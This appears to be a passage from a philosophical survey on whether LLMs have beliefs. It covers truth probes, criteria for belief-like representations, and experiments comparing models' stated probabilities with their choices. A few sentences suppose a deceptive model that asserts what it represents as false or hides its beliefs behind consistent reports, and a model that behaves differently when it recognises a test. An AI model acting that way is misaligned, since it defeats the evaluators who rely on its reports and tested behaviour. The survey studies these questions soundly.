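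These results show that two methods failed on one model, at three of its last layers, which is not enough to show that LLMs lack beliefs. Later research offers a possible explanation of the failure. A model's activations can be pictured as a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. A truth direction is a line through this space along which true sentences lie towards one end and false ones towards the other. In *Interpretability Propositional and Mechanistic Needs Behavior*, Friedman and Duede describe work by Lennart Bürger and colleagues, who found two such directions. One works for sentences in general, while the other depends on whether the sentence is affirmative or negated. A probe trained mostly on affirmative sentences could easily fail to distinguish the two.

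### Four criteria for a belief-like representation

Herrmann and Levinstein ask when a probe has found something that deserves to be called a belief. They look for an internal representation that marks a sentence as true or false, or as likely to some degree, and that the model uses to generate text. They propose four criteria for such a representation: accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use. A representation can meet each to a greater or lesser degree. Herrmann and Levinstein do not claim that LLMs have beliefs. They allow that no representation in an LLM may meet the criteria, in which case they think it would not be very useful to describe LLMs as having beliefs.

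Accuracy requires the representation to be mostly right on questions where one would expect the LLM to know the answer, because true beliefs should help to explain why LLMs perform so well. Herrmann and Levinstein connect this criterion with Davidson's principle of charity. An interpreter of an unknown language starts with obvious matters, such as whether it is raining, before moving to harder ones, such as monetary policy. The philosopher David Lewis, who developed his own account of radical interpretation in 1974, thought that an interpreter should also attribute to people the mistakes that anyone with their evidence and training would have made. Herrmann and Levinstein consider a similar standard but prefer accuracy, partly because it is hard to say which falsehoods a model should reasonably believe after training on much of the internet.

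A probe's accuracy is not enough to show that it detects what the model believes, because researchers can test accuracy only on settled questions. On those questions, the true sentences are usually also the ones that most people believe or that anyone can check online. A probe that detected either of these features would score well, but it might go wrong on controversial questions, where researchers most want to know what the model believes.

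Coherence requires the model's apparent beliefs to fit together. If a probe finds that a model is confident that Paris is in France, it should also find little confidence that Paris is not in France. It should give the same result for different wordings of the same claim, such as "the cup is to the right of the dog" and "the dog is to the left of the cup". It should also work on combined claims such as "Paris is in France and Proust was a French author". Herrmann and Levinstein give three reasons for the criterion: standard theories of rational belief require coherence, a measurement that changes with the wording is unreliable, and without coherence nobody could say what the model believes. The criterion also reflects the holism of Davidson and Lewis, who made coherence a precondition for having any beliefs.

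Researchers can test coherence without knowing what is true. Nobody knows whether the number of stars in the Milky Way is even or odd, but it must be one or the other, so the probabilities of the two should add up to 1. But many things other than belief can satisfy this criterion. For example, a probe might give each sentence x the probability that x is true and has some further property P, such as being widely believed, and give the negation of x the probability that x is false or lacks P. The two would always add up to 1, because Pr(x and P) + Pr(not-x or not-P) = 1.

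Requiring perfect coherence would also be too strict. *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that LLMs show little exact coherence of the formal kind it tests, but argues that approximate coherence is useful and that the departures from it are worth studying. Herrmann and Levinstein would agree, since people's beliefs are not perfectly coherent either.

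Uniformity requires the model to represent truth in the same way whatever the subject. A probe that works for sentences about numbers should also work for sentences about cities. Researchers could then train a probe on questions they can answer and use it on questions they can't. If the model represented truth differently in each area, it might still track truth, but researchers would not know where to look when they gave it a new sentence. Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark found some evidence of this, since the direction representing truth could differ even between affirmative and negated statements about cities. Uniformity alone is not enough either, because a model might represent whether a sentence contains a negation in the same way for every subject, and that representation would not be a belief.

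This criterion departs from interpretationism, as Herrmann and Levinstein acknowledge. For Dennett, a system has beliefs if the intentional stance reliably predicts what it does, whether or not it stores facts about cities and facts about numbers in the same format. Requiring an internal representation of truth departs even further from interpretationism. Herrmann and Levinstein accept that many theories of belief do not require one, but they defend the requirement by pointing to the evidence available for LLMs and to what researchers need. An LLM could therefore fail their test and still have beliefs by an interpretationist's standards.

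Use requires the model to rely on the representation, as a believer relies on a belief, when it works out what to write. Levinstein and Herrmann illustrate this with an uncle whose stock tips are always wrong. His nephew could make excellent forecasts by reversing the tips. Those forecasts would depend entirely on the uncle, but they would not be the uncle's beliefs, because he buys shares based on his own predictions. Similarly, a probe might extract accurate information from an LLM that the LLM never uses.

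Researchers can test for use by changing the representation and checking how the LLM's output changes. Herrmann and Levinstein give an imaginary example. A user tells an LLM that it is raining, that they don't want to get wet, and that they can take an umbrella, a newspaper or an apple. The LLM represents "umbrellas help keep people dry" as true and recommends the umbrella. Researchers then push its activations for that sentence along the truth direction towards "false" and ask again. If the LLM now recommends the newspaper, on the grounds that it gives at least some protection, this is evidence that the LLM was using the representation as a belief.

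The example works because the new answer still makes sense. Someone who no longer believed that umbrellas keep people dry, but still wanted to help the user, might suggest the newspaper. If the LLM had recommended the apple, the researchers might only have damaged the model. An experimenter therefore has to interpret the LLM's behaviour in terms of beliefs and desires even when testing its internal workings. This also explains why use is hard to establish on its own. Herrmann and Levinstein point out that true beliefs help both an honest LLM and a deceptive one, but lead them to say different things. Chisholm raised the same problem about people.

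*When Do LLMs Admit Their Mistakes?* (2025) reports experiments in which researchers changed LLMs' activations to make the models treat an answer they had just given as correct or incorrect. Models pushed towards "incorrect" took the answer back much more often than those pushed towards "correct", which rarely did. The push towards "incorrect" also made models more likely to produce further information, such as a person's birthplace, against which the answer could be checked. One would expect the same of a person who had begun to doubt what they had said. When the activations were left unchanged, the model's internal signal of whether its answer was correct matched whether it took the answer back, even when the signal did not match the truth. The signal therefore seems to reflect what the model takes to be true, which an accuracy test alone could not show.

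### A test of all four criteria

Mendozza and Søgaard (2026), in *LLM Beliefs Are in Their Heads*, applied all four criteria to LLMs. They trained simple probes on activations from the residual stream (the running set of numbers that each layer reads and adds to) and from single attention heads (the small components that move information from one word to another). The results were more encouraging for the attention heads.

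On accuracy, the probes showed that large models were strongly sensitive to whether sentences were true. On use, shifting activations along the probes' directions reliably changed the models' behavior. Coherence was only moderate. On uniformity, probes trained on varied data found truth directions that stayed consistent across subjects. Mendozza and Søgaard conclude that the evidence supports attributing propositional attitudes to LLMs on some standard philosophical theories, including minimal functionalism, which defines mental states by what they do.

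The result for uniformity suggests that earlier probes failed partly because their training data was too narrow. But even varied training sentences must have settled answers, so a probe could still be detecting what most people believe. The result for use is strongest if the model's new answers fit the altered belief, as in the switch from umbrella to newspaper. For followers of Davidson, the moderate coherence matters most, because on their view good results elsewhere cannot make up for incoherence. Neither Davidson nor Herrmann and Levinstein say how much coherence is enough.

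### The case for studying behaviour first

Friedman and Duede argue that methods of this kind are too fragile, partly because researchers tend to find the concepts they look for. For example, researchers have trained models on the moves of the board game Othello and used probes to read the state of the board from the models' activations. The results depend heavily on whether the probe sorts squares into black and white or into "mine" and "yours". A probe for truth might likewise give different results from a probe for what experts believe, even though the two properties coincide in most of the training data.

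Their main objection is that probes cannot distinguish belief from acceptance. The philosopher Michael Bratman uses "acceptance" for treating something as true for practical purposes, whether or not one believes it. For example, a lawyer preparing a defence may accept that the client is innocent while privately doubting it. Acceptances also guide behaviour, apply to many subjects and have to be fairly coherent, so they could meet all four criteria. But beliefs respond to evidence and stay the same from one context to another, while acceptances vary with what is at stake. To tell them apart, researchers have to change the evidence and the stakes and observe what the system does.

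This objection shows that using a probe in a single setting is not enough, but researchers could also use probes while varying the stakes. If a model started to represent a claim as true only when acting on it became useful, that would suggest acceptance. Herrmann and Levinstein also include behaviour in their test for use, so the disagreement is mainly about where to begin. Friedman and Duede borrow an argument from neuroscientists that nobody would discover flight by studying an ostrich feather in isolation. Researchers have to know that birds fly before they can ask what feathers contribute.

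Friedman and Duede illustrate their approach with experiments by Jiayi Geng and colleagues, who asked LLMs questions such as whether governments should ban single-use plastics. The models also had to choose between disposable and reusable cutlery. The models then debated the issue or read about it, and answered and chose again. Both their stated opinions and their choices shifted. Friedman and Duede think this finding is useful for deciding when to trust an LLM, whether or not it has real beliefs. An interpretationist can also ask whether attributing a change of belief explains both shifts better than anything else.

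LLMs' behaviour is no longer too limited to reveal beliefs, at least for agents, which weakens one of the original reasons for looking inside the models. In 2024, Herrmann and Levinstein could say that LLMs did no long-term planning and had no robust way of affecting the world. Coding agents now carry out long tasks, and other agents search the web and send emails. Researchers can also compare models' statements with their decisions. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) does this for medical screening, games and forecasting, and finds that the probabilities models state are fairly good measurements of their beliefs, especially in highly capable models.

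There are other reasons to look inside a model. Observing more behaviour helps little if the behaviour changes with every prompt, and a model that recognises a test may behave differently during it. A model's activations could reveal that it represents something as false while asserting it. But most companies do not publish the weights of their leading models, so outside researchers can often study only the models' behaviour.

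### Propositional interpretability

Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, argues for using evidence from both a system's behaviour and its internal computation. Propositional interpretability means explaining an AI system's mechanisms and behaviour in terms of attitudes such as belief, desire and credence. Its long-term aim is "thought logging", a running record of the system's most important attitudes. For a chess program, the log might record the goal of winning, a credence of 0.8 that moving the queen to f8 will win, and the resulting goal of making that move. Chalmers contrasts Davidson, whose interpreter knows only a person's behaviour, with Lewis, whose interpreter knows all the physical facts about the person. For AI, Chalmers proposes starting from the facts about the system's computation, including its inputs and outputs, and relevant facts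 about its surroundings.

On many theories, what a state represents depends on the information it carries and on how the system uses it. Chalmers therefore recommends combining probes, which test for information, with interventions, which test for use. In the Othello experiments, researchers found the activations that carried the information that a certain square held a black piece. When they changed these to indicate a white piece, the model made moves that suited a white piece there. Other interventions have had less consistent effects. Researchers edited one LLM so that it placed the Eiffel Tower in Rome, and it then advised people who wanted to see the tower to fly to Rome. But it did not complete "Rome has a tower called" with "the Eiffel Tower", whereas a person who had really changed their mind would have got both right.

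When an LLM's answers vary with the prompt, Chalmers suggests treating it as we treat people who are somewhere between believing and not believing something. He also notes that researchers can learn much less from probes about a model's goals than about its beliefs. To train a truth probe, researchers need sentences they know to be true or false, but they have no comparable list of a model's goals. Interpretationists attribute beliefs and desires together, so for now they have to infer a model's desires mainly from its behavior.

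## Tests of models' choices and objections to attributing belief, 2025 to 2026

An interpreter who attributes a belief to a model expects the belief to affect what the model says, how it responds to evidence and what it chooses. Researchers have begun to measure how consistent these are, usually by asking a model how probable a claim is and then giving it a decision that depends on whether the claim is true.

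### Stated probabilities and choices

Pal, Kitanovski and colleagues (2025), in *Incoherent Beliefs & Inconsistent Actions In Large Language Models*, tested seven models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro. They showed each model some of a patient's measurements and asked whether the patient had diabetes. The model had to answer "T" or "F", and the researchers took the probability it gave to "T" as its credence. They then revealed the remaining measurements and asked again. Bayes' theorem determines what the second credence should be, given the first and how likely the model thinks the new measurements would be in patients with and without diabetes. The models' typical error ranged from about 24 percentage points for Llama 3.1 8B to about 50 for Gemini 2.5 Flash. For every model except GPT-4o, the second credence predicted the real diagnosis less well than the first, despite the added information.

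This result may reflect the method more than the models' beliefs. Someone who thinks diabetes is slightly more likely than not, and who must answer with one letter, will write "T" every time. The probability of "T" could therefore be close to 100% even when the credence is nearer 55%.

In a second test, Pal and colleagues used open questions from the forecasting site Metaculus to ask the models how likely events were, then told them the market's probability and asked them to bet. A model that gives an event a 70% probability when the market's is 50% should bet that it will happen. No model bet in line with its stated probability more than 79% of the time, and the GPT models bet on the opposite side in most cases. Most of the models could bet correctly on a coin toss, so they could do the arithmetic. Deference to the market does not explain the result either, because someone who moved from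 70% towards 50% would bet less but still on the same side.

The bets were not random, however. When the researchers changed how the models should value their winnings, the models mostly kept betting in the same direction. An interpretationist might therefore attribute a stable opinion to a model based on its bets, and conclude that its stated probability reported that opinion poorly. But bets and stated probabilities alone are too little evidence to decide which of the two better reflects the model's opinion.

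Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, work out what must be true for a model's stated probability to be the belief behind its decisions. Their main condition is that an observer who knows the stated probability should learn nothing more about the truth from the model's choice.

Suppose a model gives each of 100 patients a 30% chance of having a heart condition, and 30 of them have it. When researchers separately ask for a decision, the model diagnoses the condition in 40 patients and rules it out in the other 60. If the 30% reflects all the information the model has about who is ill, its choice of those 40 should be unrelated to who has the condition, so about 12 of the 40 and 18 of the 60 should have it. If instead 20 of the 40 and only 10 of the 60 have it, the model must have used information about the patients that its stated 30% left out.

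Researchers can apply the condition without knowing the model's preferences, as long as they assume that these depend only on the action and on whether the patient is ill. Without this assumption, they could explain any choices by saying that the model prefers whatever it does, just as, in Dennett's example, one could explain why a lectern stays where it is by saying that it wants to stay there.

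Yamin and colleagues add that choices should shift in the right direction as the stated probability rises. They prove that a model meets both conditions exactly when its choices can't be distinguished from those of an agent that holds the stated beliefs and acts rationally, allowing for some randomness in its actions. This makes precise part of what Herrmann and Levinstein meant by "use", but without looking inside the model.

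They tested GPT-5 with minimal and with high reasoning, DeepSeek R1 and Llama 4 Scout on four kinds of diagnosis: heart disease, diabetes, and the causes of fever and of crying in children. The models could diagnose a condition, rule it out or decline to decide. In all 16 combinations of model and task, the choices carried some information that the stated probabilities did not. Knowing the choice as well as the probability reduced the error in predicting the truth by only about 5 or 6% on average for GPT-5 and DeepSeek R1, compared with 15% for Llama. Choices clearly moved in the right direction in nine combinations and clearly failed to in one.

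These numbers suggest that a strong model's stated probability is close to the belief that guides its choices, at least in diagnosis. They do not rule out deception, since a sophisticated model could keep its reports and choices consistent while hiding what it believes. Yamin and colleagues also checked whether the stated probabilities were consistent with one another. For example, the probability that a patient is ill should equal the average of the probabilities for the subgroups the patient might belong to, weighted by how likely each subgroup is. The models often failed this test, including some whose choices matched their stated probabilities well.

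### One belief behind many answers

If a model's stated probability leaves something out, the model may still have a belief that the number expresses imperfectly. In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Alex Smolin and Bryan Wilder therefore infer the belief from many answers. They gave each model 16 prompts about each of 500 cases in three areas. One area was the game Werewolf, in which one player is secretly the werewolf and the other players try to find out who it is. Some prompts asked how likely it was that a certain player was the werewolf. Others asked for a decision, such as whether to vote that player out.

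For each case, Smolin and Wilder used some of the answers to estimate a single number between 0 and 1, which they interpret as the model's degree of belief, and then used that number to predict the other answers. Their statistical method could fit only some patterns of behaviour, because it required that a higher degree of belief make the corresponding action more likely.

For the most capable models, the method correctly predicted which of two cases would get the higher answer 80 to 95% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Predictions stayed accurate for kinds of prompt, and even subject areas, that the researchers had not used to fit the method. Adding a second hidden number did not noticeably improve them. Weaker models were much less predictable and more easily swayed by presentation. They often needed a higher degree of belief to act when a prompt described the action as a bet,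 even though the payoffs were equivalent. The strongest models showed little of this effect.

This is better evidence for an interpretationist than a model's answers to factual questions, because the researchers predicted choices they had not yet looked at, a test that Dennett's lectern fails. The tasks differ from those used by Pal and colleagues, so the two studies do not show directly that newer models are more consistent, but the later study's comparison between weak and strong models suggests that they are. The later study covers only single decisions about yes-or-no questions, though, and its prompts largely specified the models' goals, so it provides much more evidence about beliefs than about desires.

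### Whether next-word predictors must be incoherent

In *LLMs Can Never Be Ideally Rational*, Goldstein argues that a system that chooses words by how likely they are to come next cannot be fully coherent, however powerful it becomes. His argument uses Dutch books, which are sets of bets that lose money whatever happens.

Suppose that horses A and B are running in the same race, so that they cannot both win. A model gives some weight to each of three views about their chances:

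| View | Weight | A wins | B wins | A or B wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.4 | 30% | 40% | 70% |
| Second | 0.3 | 10% | 20% | 30% |
| Third | 0.3 | 20% | 10% | 30% |

Each view is coherent. But suppose someone asks the model about each column in a separate conversation, and it always gives the answer with the most weight. It will say 30% for A and 40% for B, following the first view. For "A or B" it will say 30%, because the second and third views agree on that figure and together outweigh the first. The model would pay $30 for a ticket that pays $100 if A wins, and $40 for a similar ticket on B. It would also sell a ticket that pays $100 if either wins, for $30. It loses $40 whoever wins the race. A person who was unsure between the three views would average them and say 21%, 25% and 46%, which is coherent.

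Goldstein argues that the same thing happens with preferences. A model that spreads its probability over several rankings of three options may choose A over B, B over C, and C over A. Someone could then charge it a small fee for each swap and repeatedly bring it back to the option it started with. Picking answers at random according to their probabilities, as chatbots usually do, makes this problem worse.

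The argument assumes that the model's probabilities for different pieces of text are consistent with what the text means, and that the model remains uncertain about which number to give when asked how likely something is. Goldstein defends the second assumption by pointing out that text prediction rewards models for spreading their probability over the answers people might give. But developers also train chatbots by rewarding good answers, and many models now reason at length before they answer. Such a model could work out the average in its reasoning and then be almost certain that the next thing to write is "21%". *Revealed Rationality* (2026), an economics paper on the same subject, reports Tak and colleagues' finding that models often violate the standard axioms of rational choice, but do so much less when they reason more.

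Even if some incoherence is inevitable, there may be very little of it. In *Dutch Books for Language Models*, Andrews and Sarkar (2026) asked 15 models how likely a share's return on the next day was to fall in various ranges, putting each question in a separate session. One model gave 40% to one range and 38.33% to the range next to it, but 81.67% to the two together. Andrews and Sarkar then calculated how much a bettor could be sure of winning from each model. On average, it was about 0.2 cents for every dollar staked against OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, the most coherent model, and about 20 cents against Mistral Small 3.2. Irrelevant details in the prompt could increase the amount tenfold. The degree of incoherence therefore depends heavily on the model and the prompt, and cannot be determined from an argument about all next-word predictors.

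*An Investigation of Model Coherence* (2026) reports a simpler test. Researchers repeatedly asked models the same questions, chosen so that ambiguity or indifference could not explain contradictory answers. Leading models rarely contradicted themselves, but models that researchers had trained further on narrow tasks, often to study bad behaviour, did so frequently. This is a reason for caution in generalising from such models to belief in LLMs as a whole.

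Goldstein agrees that interpretationists don't have to require perfect coherence. His stronger objection is that people and LLMs have different kinds of lapses. We can explain a person's lapses as noise, or as the effect of particular biases on an otherwise sensible pattern. He argues that an LLM's lapses follow from the probabilities it assigns to the next piece of text. These probabilities explain everything the model writes, so they seem to explain it better than beliefs and desires do.

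But the movements of particles also explain everything Dennett's stockbroker does. Nobody can find out an LLM's next-word probabilities without running it, so they are of little use in predicting what it will do. To predict a model's vote in Werewolf, it is much better to ask who the model thinks the werewolf is. Goldstein allows that an interpretationist could be satisfied with a system that mostly acts on its beliefs and desires, apart from random noise. Smolin and Wilder found that a simple account of this kind predicts the behavior of capable models well.

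Goldstein also doubts that coherent representations inside an LLM would count as beliefs, because the model selects text by its probability rather than by how well it satisfies a desire. He concedes that a network could in principle represent how valuable different outcomes are and adjust its next-word probabilities accordingly. Training that rewards success at tasks puts some pressure on a network to develop this way, but whether it has done so is a question for research on its internal workings.

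### Quasi-belief and the charge of over-attribution

Chalmers, in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, would conclude only that a model has quasi-beliefs, even if its behaviour were coherent enough to satisfy any interpretationist. A system has a quasi-belief that it is raining if an appropriate method of interpretation would make sense of its behaviour by attributing that belief to it. Interpretationists offer this as a theory of what belief is, but Chalmers uses it only to define a new term and leaves open whether LLMs also have real beliefs. He points out that most philosophers do not think the right behaviour is enough for belief, and that even simple systems have quasi-beliefs, such as a robot vacuum cleaner with a map of an apartment.

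Interpretationists will answer that there is nothing more to real belief. No experiment on choices can settle this disagreement, because the model would behave the same whichever side was right. Critics therefore need to say what else belief requires. Block's lookup-table machine has quasi-beliefs without beliefs, but LLMs do not merely retrieve stored answers, so critics must name something else that LLMs lack. Someone who only wants to predict or explain what an LLM does can attribute quasi-beliefs to it without settling the disagreement.

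In *How Should We Interpret Large Language Models?*, DeVita objects that interpretationism attributes beliefs and desires to too many things. He thinks that saying a robot vacuum cleaner wants to clean the apartment can explain its movements without describing anything real. In his view, words such as "believe" and "want" refer to states of minds and brains, and using them for LLMs suggests that LLMs have the same kinds of states. He adds that people evolved to read other people's minds. An LLM's fluent text can trigger this ability, just as a decoy can attract a duck, so our readiness to see beliefs in an LLM is poor evidence that it has them.

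The last point is right, but it does not affect predictions that researchers have checked against a model's later choices. The claim about words begs the question, since interpretationists deny that "belief" names a kind of brain state. Dennett would say of the vacuum cleaner what he said of the thermostat, that it has at most a very thin sort of belief. DeVita is more convincing about the risk of misunderstanding. A reader who learns that a chatbot "wants" to help may well imagine feelings that nobody has shown it to have.

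DeVita does not think quasi-belief solves the problem, because he finds explanations that use it psychological in name only. He proposes more neutral descriptions, such as a "B-state", which links a query to the information a system holds and to an answer with a degree of certainty between 0 and 1. This avoids misleading associations but leaves out much of what makes beliefs useful in explanation. A B-state concerns the answer to a query, whereas the interpreter of a Werewolf player wants to know how one opinion will affect its votes, bets and later statements. Adding those connections would turn a B-state into something very like a quasi-belief.

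### Which entity has the beliefs

Millions of people may use the same LLM at once, and it may say different things to each of them, so it is unclear what exactly has the beliefs. Chalmers favours a virtual entity that belongs to a single conversation. Memory holds this entity together, since each step of the computation takes in the record of the steps before it. He rejects the abstract model because it is only a set of numbers, and the particular computer because a company may process successive messages of one conversation on different machines.

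Beckmann and Butlin (2026), in *Where is the Mind?*, defend a related view, that the best candidate for the mind is a virtual instance of the model. They argue that the model's attention mechanism, which carries information forward from earlier words, creates links across a text rather like the psychological links across a person's life. But they also take seriously two views that identify the mind with a persona, a character the model can adopt, either within one instance or across the model as a whole. They think these views are plausible because researchers have found directions in models' activations that correspond to character traits, and have shown that training a model to misbehave in one narrow task can change its character much more widely.

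For an interpretationist, the question is which entity's beliefs best predict behaviour, and Smolin and Wilder tried to measure this. They had two models reason about a case several times from the same starting point, then asked for a probability several times after each piece of reasoning. About half the variation in a model's answers to the same case depended on which piece of reasoning preceded them. Answers given after one piece of reasoning still helped predict decisions made after another, but answers and decisions that followed the same reasoning usually matched better.

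The best choice therefore depends on the belief. If a model gives the same answer about the capital of France in every conversation, there is no reason to attribute a separate belief to each. But an opinion it has just formed about a suspected werewolf belongs to that conversation. Goldstein gives another reason to consider conversations separately. If a model's estimates of 30% for A and 40% for B appear earlier in the conversation, it can use them to put "A or B" at 70%, and so avoid the Dutch book. This supports the suggestion that each conversation has its own agent, which Goldstein and Levinstein discussed as a reply to the problem of instability.

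### Consciousness and degrees of belief

The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel's account of belief gives a reason to think that LLMs may lack beliefs because they lack consciousness. On his view, to believe something is to fit the stereotype of a person who believes it. Someone who believes there is milk in the fridge will tend to say so, to look there when making tea, and to feel surprised if there is none. An LLM that is not conscious could match the first two tendencies, if it had some way of acting, but could not feel surprise.

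One reply to this objection is that fitting a stereotype is a matter of degree, so a system that lacked the feelings might still fit well enough for many purposes. This reply is better than pointing out that a sleeping person still believes there is milk in the fridge. That example shows that a belief need not be conscious at every moment, but not that something which is never conscious could have one, since the sleeper would still feel surprised if they woke up and found the fridge empty. Alex Grzankowski and colleagues take a compatible position in a 2025 defence of attributing mental states to LLMs, accepting modest attributions of belief but urging more caution about consciousness. Interpretationists can agree, because felt surprise matters to their predictions only through what the believer says and does.

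"Degree of belief" is ambiguous here, because a system can be more or less sure of something and can also be more or less of a believer. A model that said rain was 90% likely but ignored this figure in everything else it did would express a high credence but hardly count as having one. Smolin and Wilder offer a way to measure the second kind of degree. As models become more capable, their choices depend more closely on a single inferred belief, with no obvious point at which belief begins. Goldstein suggests that a model might fit the ordinary stereotype of a believer if it behaves coherently as often as people do. To find out whether a model is that coherent, researchers would need to put the same sets of questions to people, whose choices also change with the wording.
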